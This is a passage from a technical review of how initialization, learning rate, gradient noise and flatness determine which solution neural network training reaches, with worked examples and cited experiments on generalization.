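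$$e^{-c\,\alpha^D}$$

for some constant $c$. With two layers and $c = 1$, a start of $\alpha = 10$ requires a loss of about $10^{-43}$, and $\alpha = 20$ requires about $10^{-174}$. The CIFAR10 network of Soudry and colleagues had only reached $3 \times 10^{-5}$ after 4,000 passes.

Moroshko and colleagues found in simulations that even tiny problems with moderate starting sizes and realistic losses matched neither extreme. The theorems about infinitely long training are correct, but practical training never reaches the stage they describe, so the solution an engineer gets still depends on where training began.

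### Low rank and the limits of norms

Small starts also favour low-rank matrices. Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$ start equal and contribute a product $s = ab$ to the output. If the data pull on this product with strength $g$, it grows at the rate $2gs$, so a larger product grows faster. If two independent products both start at $10^{-6}$ and one has twice the pull of the other, the weaker one has reached only 0.001 when the stronger one reaches 1. If both start at 0.1, the weaker one has reached 0.32 by then.

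A product of weight matrices behaves similarly. When the weights start very small, a few strong directions grow first, and if these are enough to fit the data, training stops before the others become noticeable. The resulting matrix has low rank. This can also explain why gradient descent sometimes found matrices that were too simple in the rank-two experiments of the previous section.

Researchers first tried to describe this tendency with a norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that matrix factorization started near zero minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, but Vardi reports that later work refuted the general conjecture. In some problems, gradient descent may even drive entries of the matrix towards infinity, which makes every norm grow without bound.

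A two-by-two matrix shows how low rank and small norm can conflict. Suppose that three entries are known and the fourth, $x$, is not:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product of the two singular values is 1 for every $x$. At $x = 0$ both are 1 and the nuclear norm is smallest. At $x = 100$ they are about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is almost of rank one, although its norm is large. A method biased toward low rank will therefore make $x$ large, while one biased toward a small norm will set it to zero. Vardi describes evidence that gradient descent from an infinitesimal initialization is equivalent to a greedy search for low rank, which is not known to be equivalent to minimizing any single function.

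For a single ReLU unit trained with squared loss, the negative result is stronger. Vardi reports a proof that if gradient descent from zero always reaches the interpolating solution that minimizes some function of the weights, that function must have the same value for all non-zero weights, so it can't identify which solution is reached. Gradient descent does approximately minimize the ordinary norm, since it reaches a solution whose norm is at most twice the smallest possible among interpolating solutions.

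When a model has more than one layer, distance from the start does not exactly describe which solution is reached either. In the diagonal network, Woodworth and colleagues compared the solution that gradient descent reaches with the interpolating solution whose weights are nearest to the start. The two agree for very large and very small starts but differ in between. The architecture also matters. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) trained fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks on the same data, starting from the same coefficients. The three followed different paths, even though all three can compute only linear functions.

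### When the selected solution is poor

Even when we know exactly which solution gradient descent will reach, that solution may still be a poor one. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) studied linear regression with more features than examples, where gradient descent starting from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution. They describe how this solution can fail when the true signal "bleeds" into other features.

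Their use of waves at evenly spaced points makes the solution easy to calculate. With $n$ points, waves of frequency $k$, $k+n$, $k+2n$ and so on have identical values at every training point. Suppose the correct function is one of these waves and the model has $10n$ frequencies. Ten waves then fit the data equally well, and the minimum-norm solution gives each a tenth of the correct coefficient. The training error is zero, but the mean squared error on fresh inputs is 90% of that of a model that always predicts zero.

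Sparse solutions, which small starting weights favour in the diagonal network, have the opposite weakness. They can pick out the relevant features, but they fit any noise in the targets with a few large coefficients. The minimum-norm solution spreads the noise over many features, where it does little harm. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid that first finds the signal with a sparse method and then fits the remaining noise by spreading it over many features. Even the best interpolating solution has an extra error of roughly $\sigma^2 n/d$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, so fitting noise is harmless only when the number of features $d$ is far larger than the number of examples $n$.

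*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) gives an artificial problem that comes closer to the exponential bias that would defeat the argument from rarity. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. Each weight has a random bit in each example, and part of the loss penalizes the weight only on examples where its bit is 1. If a weight's bit is 0 in all $n$ training examples, the weight can grow without raising that part of the training loss, but its growth raises the loss on fresh examples.

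Only about one weight in $2^n$ has this property. Yet Amir and colleagues added a second term that steers full-batch gradient descent from zero towards exactly these weights. SGD that uses each example only once avoids the problem. Their proof needs more than three billion weights for 20 examples and 100 steps, and the loss was designed to cause the failure, so the construction is a poor model of image classification. But it rules out a general theorem that gradient descent from zero is safe, even for convex losses.

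### Starting from random labels

To construct the bad starting weights, Liu and colleagues made several copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorized them, or come as close as it could. Then they used its weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the original images with the correct labels.

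The experiments used four architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) and four datasets, which were CIFAR10, CIFAR100, CINIC10 (a larger collection of similar images) and a reduced version of ImageNet. In most cases the second stage fitted the correct labels perfectly, about as quickly as training from an ordinary start. But test accuracy was lower by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest loss on CIFAR100 and smaller losses for DenseNet40. Making more randomly labelled copies of each image made the final solution worse.

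Liu and colleagues then added three common techniques to plain SGD, separately and together. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the images. $\ell_2$ regularization adds a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. Momentum adds part of the previous update to each new one. The table gives the average test accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR10 over five runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every row.

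| Training method | Ordinary start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| $\ell_2$ regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum and $\ell_2$ regularization | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Momentum and data augmentation | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| $\ell_2$ regularization and data augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

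Any one of the aids removes most of the damage, and all three together remove it completely. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization matters far more for generalization than most researchers had assumed. The momentum result does not fit this conclusion well, because momentum adds no penalty for complicated solutions, yet on its own it brought the accuracy within 0.2 points of the result from an ordinary start. At the usual setting of 0.9, momentum moves the weights up to ten times as far under a steady gradient, so longer steps may have allowed SGD to leave the bad region. Liu and colleagues note that unusually large learning rates might let plain SGD escape, but they kept to standard schedules to separate the two effects.

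The distances the weights travelled suggest why plain SGD failed. Liu and colleagues divided the distance between the initial and final weights by the norm of the final weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, this ratio was 0.95 from an ordinary start but only 0.21 from the random-label start. Plain SGD evidently found a solution near its starting point, much as it finds the nearest solution in linear regression, and kept much of the complicated function the network had learned from the random labels. With all three aids the ratio was 12.4, but this exaggerates the distance because $\ell_2$ regularization shrinks the final weights, and therefore the denominator.

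The experiment bears directly on the second premise of the argument from rarity. Both starts use the same network and training images, so the share of bad solutions is the same for both under any fixed measure. If "bad" means a test accuracy below 60%, plain SGD ended at a bad solution in nearly every run from the random-label start and in none from the other. Nobody has measured the share of such solutions for a network of this size. If it is as tiny as the argument predicts, SGD from the random-label start has an astronomically large bias towards bad solutions. No general property of SGD can therefore guarantee the second premise, and any correct version of the premise must specify how training begins.

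The result does not show that SGD is likely to reach these solutions in normal use. The five runs that started from ordinary random weights had test accuracies with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Random weights also tend to produce simple functions, so a standard initialization would almost never produce a network that has memorized arbitrary labels for 50,000 images. If the second premise refers to SGD from a standard random start, this experiment does not contradict it.

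### Warm starts

A less extreme version of the problem occurs in practice. When new data arrive, engineers often continue training an existing network instead of restarting from random weights, which is called a warm start. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) cites Ash and Adams's earlier finding that warm starts speed up training but worsen generalization. The first round of training uses correct labels here, so the harm does not require a deliberately bad start.

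Researchers treat this as one form of lost plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. In a common test, the network trains on half of the data and then on all of it. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) ran both stages for 100 passes and compared several remedies. Penalties on the weights raised accuracy above that of a network trained from scratch in most of the smaller networks, but did not help VGG16. Resetting the last layer worked better there, as did "shrink and perturb", which scales the weights down and adds random noise. The paper's own method, which also rescales the weights, did better still. These results are consistent with the theory of initialization size, since smaller weights leave the network freer to learn new features. They do not prove it, because resetting and noise also erase part of what the network learned.

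Two other studies from 2025 changed the learning rate instead. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* found that a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls almost eliminates the damage from a warm start. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that raising the learning rate again, relative to the size of the weights, can restore much of the feature learning seen early in training. Lost plasticity is also less of a problem when the data change gradually, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*

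A network with a warm start continues from weights left by earlier training, which the usual random initialization would almost never produce. The rarity of bad solutions under that initialization therefore gives much less assurance that the network will avoid them.

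## What the learning rate and gradient noise select

Several results in the previous section assume infinitely small steps, so gradient descent follows the slope of the loss down from its starting point. Practical training uses long steps and small random batches. Both can move the weights away from a solution that fits the data perfectly, so SGD may fail to converge to some solutions, however close it starts.

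### Why long steps rule out sharp solutions

Near a solution, the loss along any one direction is roughly quadratic. If $x$ is the distance from the solution and $h$ the curvature, the loss is $\tfrac12 h x^2$ and its gradient is $hx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,x_t$$

The distance shrinks only if $\eta h$ is below 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature must therefore be below 20. The table shows how the distance changes from a starting value of 0.001.

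| Curvature $h$ | Factor per step | Distance after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | $9 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.000005 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 0.12 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 640,000 |

The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the most curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can settle at a solution only if the sharpness there is at most $2/\eta$. Almost every starting point near a sharper solution leads away from it, so gradient descent has zero probability density on such solutions. This is a stronger bias than any exponential factor, which would make the density small but not zero.

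This bias acts on weights rather than directly on functions. Take the model $y = abx$ with a single training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and half the squared error as the loss. Every pair $(a, b)$ with $ab = 1$ fits the example, and the sharpness of a solution is $a^2 + b^2$. The pair (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2 and (10, 0.1) has about 100, although both compute the same function. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out the second pair but not the first, so training can still find the function. If the target is $s$ instead of 1, the flattest solution has a sharpness of $2|s|$, so this learning rate rules out every function with a slope above 10 in absolute value.

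Logistic loss weakens the effect. Its curvature with respect to the network's output is 0.25 when the output is 0 but only 0.00005 when the output is 10 on the correct side. A linear classifier that separates the training data is therefore always stable once its weights are large enough. The stability limit still affects the path training takes, but it doesn't permanently exclude any separating direction.

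### Training at the edge of stability

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which gradient descent reached the limit and kept reducing the loss. The researchers trained a Vision Transformer, an image network built from the same components as language models, on part of CIFAR10 with squared loss and full batches. The learning rate was 0.01, which puts the limit on sharpness at 200. The sharpness rose from the start and reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then oscillated increasingly widely along the sharpest direction, and the training loss went up. Training did not diverge, because the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200 and the oscillation died down. The cycle then began again. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly. Researchers call this regime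 the edge of stability.

The quadratic picture cannot explain the drop, because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. Suppose the weights are at $\bar w + xu$, where $u$ is the sharpest direction and $x$ is the current displacement along it. Keeping one more term in the expansion of the gradient gives

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

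where $S$ is the sharpness. The middle term changes sign with $x$ at each swing and averages out. The last term depends on $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. A swing ten times as large has a hundred times the effect, which is why the sharpness falls so abruptly.

Cohen and colleagues then average over the oscillation to get a smooth path, the central flow. When only one direction is oscillating, it is

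$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\,\overline{x^2}\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Only one value of the average squared swing $\overline{x^2}$ keeps the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$, so the equation needs no fitted constant. The central flow moves down the loss after removing any part of the movement that would raise the sharpness. The derivation is informal, but the flow closely predicted the smoothed training path of several kinds of network. It cannot reproduce the cycles themselves. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the swings, which makes that size lag behind the sharpness and reproduces the overshoot and the damped oscillation that follows.

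The learning rate therefore affects which solution training reaches as well as how fast it gets there. Even without any randomness, two runs that start from the same weights follow nearly the same path only until the one with the larger learning rate reaches its sharpness limit, and then they separate. Why the sharpness rises is still unexplained, and Cohen and colleagues leave a central flow for SGD as an open question.

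### Noise from small batches

If every batch contains $m$ examples drawn independently from the $n$ training examples, the noise in SGD's gradient has covariance

$$\Sigma(w) = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\nabla\ell_i - \nabla L\big)\big(\nabla\ell_i - \nabla L\big)^{\top}$$

Making batches four times as large halves the typical size of the noise. The formula also shows that the noise is strongest in the directions where the gradients of individual examples differ most.

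With squared loss, the gradient on training example $i$ is the error, $f_w(x_i) - y_i$, times the gradient of the output. At an interpolating solution all the errors are zero, so all the gradients are zero and the minibatch noise vanishes. The noise therefore cannot move SGD from one interpolating solution to another.

The noise can still prevent SGD from reaching a solution that full-batch gradient descent would reach. Suppose a model fits two examples perfectly at $x = 0$, where the loss has curvature 20 on one example and 0 on the other. The average curvature is 10, so full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.15 halves the distance to $x = 0$ at each step. With the same learning rate, SGD that uses one randomly chosen example at a time either doubles the distance or leaves it unchanged, with equal probability, so it moves away from the solution. *Stochastic Training is Not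 Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier analyses of this kind, which found that SGD converges to flatter solutions than gradient descent does.

They also review an approximation for modest learning rates, in which SGD on average follows the gradient of a modified loss:

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)\rVert^2$$

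The expected squared norm of a batch gradient is the squared norm of the full gradient plus the total variance of the noise. SGD therefore behaves as if the loss included a penalty on gradient noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. With squared loss, this penalty is zero at every interpolating solution, so it can affect which one SGD reaches only through the path taken before the fit is exact.

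### Noise in the labels

Random errors in the labels keep the noise alive. Return to the model $y = abx$ with $x = 1$ and a target of 1, and add a fresh random number to the target at every step. If $r$ is the error on the noisy target, one update changes the difference between the squared weights to

$$a_{t+1}^2 - b_{t+1}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(a_t^2 - b_t^2)$$

Without label noise, $r$ falls to zero and the difference stops changing, so the solution depends on the starting weights. With label noise of variance 1, $r^2$ averages about 1 throughout training, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the difference halves every 6,000 to 7,000 steps. Starting from (4, 0.25), where the sharpness is 16, the weights drift towards (1, 1), the flattest solution. Apart from small fluctuations, the product $ab$ stays at 1, so the solution becomes flatter without changing the network's predictions.

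This drift does not always lead to flatter solutions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved the case of deep linear networks with several outputs and noisy labels. For small learning rates, they take SGD to select the solution with the least gradient noise. That solution is the flattest only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction. They measure sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rather than the largest one.

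Their formula gives a sharpness of 8 for the flattest solution of a two-layer network that copies two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs.

| Noise variance in output 1 | Noise variance in output 2 | Sharpness of the selected solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 146 |

Label noise reaches the first layer's gradient through the second-layer weights. Large weights on the output with less label noise add little noise to that gradient and allow smaller weights in the first layer, which reduces the noise from the other output. SGD therefore selects a solution with very uneven weights and high curvature. In experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers, uneven label noise again led to sharper solutions. Switching to full-batch training stopped the drift toward sharper solutions.

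In the linear model, however, all the solutions compute the same function on the training inputs. If those inputs vary in every direction, the solutions also agree on all other inputs, so whether SGD reaches a solution with a sharpness of 8 or 146 does not affect predictions on new data.

### Where SGD spends its time

If the noise never vanishes and the learning rate stays constant, SGD does not settle down. It wanders between groups of solutions, and the useful quantity is the fraction of time it spends near each. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, proved that for small learning rates this fraction is approximately

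$$\mu_i \propto e^{-E_i/\eta}$$

where the energy $E_i$ depends on the loss and on the statistics of the noise. In physics, the same formula describes how often a system in thermal equilibrium visits each of its states, with the temperature in place of $\eta$.

This is a true exponential bias. If two groups differ in energy by 0.1, SGD spends about 22,000 times as long near the lower one at a learning rate of 0.01, and about $10^{43}$ times as long at 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.01, an energy difference of only 0.13 is enough to produce the factor of 500,000 required in the earlier example. Whether this bias favours bad solutions depends on what determines the energy.

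For Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and at every point, the answer is simple:

$$E_i = \frac{2L_i}{\sigma^2}$$

Only a difference in loss can give one solution an exponential advantage over another. Interpolating solutions all have the same training loss, so finer effects decide between them, such as how much low-loss volume surrounds each. SGD would then resemble random sampling. Adding a penalty on the weights makes their losses differ, and SGD concentrates on the solutions with the lowest penalized loss, whether or not they do well on new data.

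Real minibatch noise is not constant. Azizian and colleagues cite experiments in which its variance grew in proportion to the loss, and they work out a case where it also grows with the curvature. In one dimension, the number of steps needed to leave a minimum is then roughly

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{barrier}}}{L_{\min}}\right)^{2/(h\sigma^2\eta)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ now sets the strength of the noise relative to the loss. Suppose the loss at the barrier is 100 times the loss at the minimum, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Leaving a minimum with curvature 10 takes about 10,000 steps, and leaving one with curvature 1 takes about $10^{40}$. The depth of the minimum enters only through a logarithm, so a flat minimum can hold SGD longer than a deeper but sharper one.

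True error does not appear in either formula, so if the bad solutions for some task were flatter or had less noise around them, SGD would favour them exponentially.

The theorem also requires noise at every point, but with squared loss the noise vanishes wherever the model fits the training data exactly. For that case, Azizian and colleagues cite work by Wojtowytsch on a continuous approximation of SGD, whose long-run distribution concentrates on the solutions where the noise vanishes. Their own theorem is better suited to training with a penalty on the weights, because the gradients of individual examples then usually stay nonzero.

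### How long the preference takes to appear

A strong long-run preference has little effect if training stops before it appears. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) showed that the average number of steps SGD needs to reach the lowest minimum grows like $e^{E/\eta}$, where $E$ now measures the hardest climb it may face on the way.

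They tested this on a function of two variables with three minima in a row. SGD started near the middle one, and the lowest was at one end. In some runs, SGD first fell into the minimum at the opposite end, which was deeper than the middle one, and the time it took to climb out dominated the average time to reach the lowest minimum. Across 500 runs for each learning rate, the logarithm of this average rose almost exactly in proportion to $1/\eta$.

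With constant noise of variance 1, climbing a barrier of height $b$ takes about $e^{2b/\eta}$ steps. The CIFAR10 runs described in the background section lasted about 137,000 updates, which would typically be enough to cross barriers up to about 0.6 at a learning rate of 0.1, 0.06 at 0.01 and 0.006 at 0.001. Lowering the learning rate strengthens the long-run preference but makes it far slower to take effect. The standard practice of cutting the rate in stages leaves SGD stuck near where it was when the rate was cut.

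*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SGD as moving between valleys early in training and then freezing in one of them. In this account, stronger noise delays the freezing and raises the chance of ending in a flatter valley, even when every valley is stable. SGD can therefore become biased toward flat solutions without reaching its long-run distribution.

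Freezing can also help prove a generalization guarantee. Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks based on Loss Surface Implicit Regularization*, let the learning rate shrink at least as fast as $1/t$. They show that, under several assumptions about the shape of the expected loss, SGD with Gaussian noise enters a neighbourhood of that loss's local minima and, with high probability, stays there. Their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss does not explicitly depend on the number of weights. But a local minimum of the expected loss can still have a high loss, so a small gap guarantees a good solution only if the training loss is also low.

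### Training without the noise

Geiping and colleagues tested whether networks need gradient noise to generalize. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with all 50,000 images in every batch and reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. Both methods used random data augmentation. Accuracy stayed above 95% when they removed that randomness too.

Default full-batch training found sharp solutions that fitted the training data poorly and did badly on new images. To make full-batch training work, Geiping and colleagues had to take more steps, limit the size of the gradient and add explicit regularization. One of their regularizers was the penalty on batch gradients from the modified loss above, which imitates the average effect of the noise. The experiment therefore shows that the randomness itself isn't necessary, though training may still need the bias that the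 randomness normally produces.

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found that the value of noise depends on whether training repeats its data. They varied the batch size for image networks and GPT-2-small, an early language model, and compared the runs after equal numbers of updates. With repeated passes over a limited dataset, large batches did better at first, but small batches often overtook them and ended with a lower loss on new data. Large batches were consistently better when the training data was fresh or nearly fresh.

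Vyas and colleagues increased the batch size partway through training to test whether the noisy runs had moved to a different kind of solution. The loss quickly dropped and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, sometimes with a delay. The networks also came to compute similar functions. In this setting, noise slows progress along a common path, which they call the "golden path".

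With fresh data there is no fixed training set to memorize, so the distinction between good and bad interpolating solutions doesn't apply to these runs. It does apply to the repeated-data runs, where noise often helped.

### When stable solutions cannot overfit

For one kind of network, the stability limit leads to a guarantee about new data. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied regression with a single input and one hidden layer. Such a network computes a line with bends in it. If its sharpness is at most $2/\eta$ and the inputs lie between $-x_{\max}$ and $x_{\max}$, with $x_{\max} \ge 1$, then

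$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{1}{2} + x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}$$

The left side adds up the changes of slope at the bends, each weighted by $g$. The number of hidden units does not appear in the inequality. At zero training loss, a learning rate of 0.1 allows a weighted total of up to 9.5, while a rate of 0.5 allows only 1.5. In the paper's experiments, larger learning rates gave smoother functions with fewer bends, much as a penalty favouring sparse solutions would.

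A function that fits noisy labels exactly must change slope sharply. If $n$ inputs are evenly spaced and each label contains independent noise, a function through all the points needs slopes proportional to $n$ that change at almost every point. The total change of slope is then proportional to $n^2$, so such a solution is stable only if the learning rate shrinks like $1/n^2$. With any fixed learning rate and enough data, gradient descent cannot settle at an interpolating solution. The argument from rarity concerns only interpolating solutions, so it does not apply here.

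The stable solutions generalize well without interpolating the training data. Away from the ends of the data, the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. If the training loss is also no higher than that of the true function, the squared error shrinks like $n^{-4/5}$, which is nearly the best possible rate. A thousand times as much data then cuts the bound on the error about 250-fold, whereas the worst-case error of networks in the kernel regime falls at most about 100-fold.

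Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a training loss that low, although it did in their experiments over a wide range of learning rates. A learning rate that is too large is also harmful, because it rules out the true function if that function bends too much.

### Many input dimensions

The restriction to the middle of the data matters because $g$ is tiny near the ends. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a bend at 0.8 is weighted about a hundredth as much as a bend at 0. This poorly controlled region is small when there is only one input variable. But when data are spread evenly through a ball in many dimensions, most of them lie near the surface, where the stability limit constrains the function only weakly.

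*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for inputs spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, stable solutions still cannot overfit in the limit of infinite data, but the guaranteed gap shrinks only like $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$. In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes about four million times as much data. The paper also shows that no guarantee covering all stable solutions can improve faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, so a tighter proof would not remove the slowdown in high dimensions. At that rate, halving the gap in 100 dimensions takes about $10^{15}$ times as much data. For solutions that keep the norm of the weights small, halving the known bound takes 16 times as much data in any dimension.

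This happens because a hidden unit can avoid the stability limit by being active on only a few training points. Such a unit adds little to the average curvature, even if its weights are large. A high-dimensional ball has exponentially many separate caps near its surface, so a network can contain a great many of these units, each fitting the noise in a few points. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering".

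It also happened in training. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9, the sharpness hovered around the limit of 2.2, and each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data. The network overfitted, with a squared error of about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\ell_2$ regularization, the error was about 0.06. Because the second run also added regularization, the comparison does not prove that the higher learning rate caused the overfitting. But the overfitted solution was flat enough for gradient descent to stay there at that rate.

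## Flat regions and the volume around a solution

Sharpness measures the curvature of the loss in only one direction, the steepest. The volume of the low-loss region around a solution depends on how far the weights can move in every direction before the loss rises, and there are as many directions as weights. Researchers have measured this volume to explain why SGD finds good solutions, and they usually find far more of it around good solutions than around bad ones. This difference alone doesn't determine how often SGD, or even a random draw, ends on a bad solution.

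### Three kinds of volume

Papers use the words "volume" and "basin" for three different quantities:

- the local volume, which is the size of the low-loss region around one solution;
- the basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which training leads to that region;
- the total volume of all interpolating solutions with a given true error.

The share of solutions that are bad depends on the total volumes of good and bad solutions, while the probability that gradient descent ends on a bad solution depends on the basins of attraction and how likely training is to start in each. Most experiments estimate only the local volume around a solution, which is the easiest of these quantities to estimate.

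A loss with one weight shows that a solution with more low-loss volume around it can have a smaller basin of attraction. Suppose the weight starts at a random point on an interval of length 10, and the loss has two valleys. The bad valley has a low-loss floor of length 0.1, but gradient descent reaches it from 8 units of the interval. The good valley has a floor of length 1, but gradient descent reaches it from only the other 2 units. A random point on either floor is in the good valley 91% of the time, yet gradient descent ends in the bad valley 80% of the time.

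The number of regions matters too. Suppose one bad region fills a fraction $10^{-20}$ of the weight space, while $10^{15}$ separate good regions fill $10^{-30}$ each. Every good region is ten billion times smaller than the bad one, but together they have 100,000 times its volume.

According to *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021), networks simple enough for statistical physics to analyse can also have many narrow regions that generalize poorly and far fewer wide, flat regions that generalize well. Solutions with a high margin are exponentially rare compared with those that have no margin, but they cluster together to form the wide regions. Simple algorithms reach these regions even though a random draw would usually miss them. Pakman and colleagues found a similar advantage of gradient training over random sampling in networks with two-valued weights.

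### From width to volume

Near a solution, the loss usually rises by about $\tfrac12 h_i x^2$ at a distance $x$ along a direction with curvature $h_i$. If the loss may rise by at most $c$, the low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with volume

$$V = \omega_N \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h_i}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $\omega_N$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $N$ dimensions.

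The widths multiply, so a region that is 1% wider than another along each of 10,000 directions has about $10^{43}$ times the volume. A plot of the loss along any single direction would barely show the difference. Doubling only the largest curvature doubles the sharpness but reduces the volume by just 29%. Sharpness and volume can therefore rank the same two solutions differently.

### Bad solutions made with mislabelled data

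Ordinary training so rarely produces a very bad solution that experimenters have to make one. Wu, Zhu and E introduced a method for this in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*. They added an "attack set" of examples with deliberately wrong labels and minimized

$$L_{\text{train}}(w) + \gamma\,L_{\text{attack}}(w)$$

A large enough network can fit both the correct training examples and the attack set. It then makes no errors on the correct examples, but the wrong labels in the attack set worsen its predictions on new examples. Changing $\gamma$ or the size of the attack set produces solutions of different quality.

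Wu, Zhu and E trained a network with 3,781 weights on 512 correctly labeled images from either MNIST or SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and used the remaining training images as the attack set. For CIFAR10, they trained a network with about half a million weights on 10,000 correctly labeled images. The worse solutions had larger curvatures for both networks. They wanted to compare basins of attraction but found them too hard to estimate directly, so they used summaries of the Hessian instead. For the small network, they used the product of the largest curvatures, which could not separate solutions with similar test accuracy.

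They also trained networks from four initial distributions, six times each, and always reached a good solution. From this they inferred that the basins of bad solutions have almost no volume. But 24 good results in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that bad basins contain less than about 12% of the starting points, averaged over the four distributions.

Huang, Emam and colleagues estimated local volumes in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They used a "poisoned" loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra examples. Two ResNet18 networks with the same initial weights both reached 100% training accuracy on SVHN, but test accuracy was 97.1% after ordinary training and 28.2% after poisoned training. In this comparison, good solutions had at least $10^{10,000}$ times the volume of bad ones.

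Even that ratio doesn't prove that bad solutions are rare, because there may be many more of them. SVHN has 26,032 test images in ten classes. The number of ways to label them with 28.2% accuracy is about $10^{22,000}$ times the number of ways to label them with 97.1% accuracy. If every labelling had a region of the size measured at its accuracy, and the good regions were $10^{10,000}$ times larger than the bad ones, bad solutions would still have about $10^{12,000}$ times as much total volume. Most bad labellings probably have much smaller regions than the one measured, since an arbitrary pattern of errors is hard for a network to express. But then the conclusion that bad solutions are rare depends on regions that weren't measured.

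The bad solutions were also close to SGD's path. On a small task with points arranged in spirals, Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from many stages of that path. Each time, they found a nearby solution with test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. SGD itself reached 98.5%.

Huang and colleagues also built a task on which flatness favours a worse rule. Two classes of points formed rings, and the correct boundary between them was a circle. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, the network learned the circle. When they narrowed the gap, a circular boundary had to pass so close to the points that small changes in the weights would cause errors. SGD then found irregular boundaries that stayed further from most of the points.

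### Estimating the volume around a trained network

To estimate local volume, Huang and colleagues chose 3,000 random directions and measured how far the weights could move in each before the loss reached 0.1. If $r(u)$ is the distance in direction $u$, the volume is

$$V = \omega_N\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(u)^N\big]$$

This covers only the part of the region that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the region. Scherlis and Belrose found a more serious problem, which is that the estimate is almost always far too small in large networks, even though it is correct on average.

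Take an ellipsoid in 10,000 dimensions whose half-width is 10 along half of its axes and 1 along the rest. A random direction has a component along every axis, so a line from the center in that direction reaches the surface at a distance of about 1.4, because of the narrow axes. A ball of that radius has about $10^{-3,500}$ of the ellipsoid's volume. The rest lies in directions so rare that no practical number of random samples would include one.

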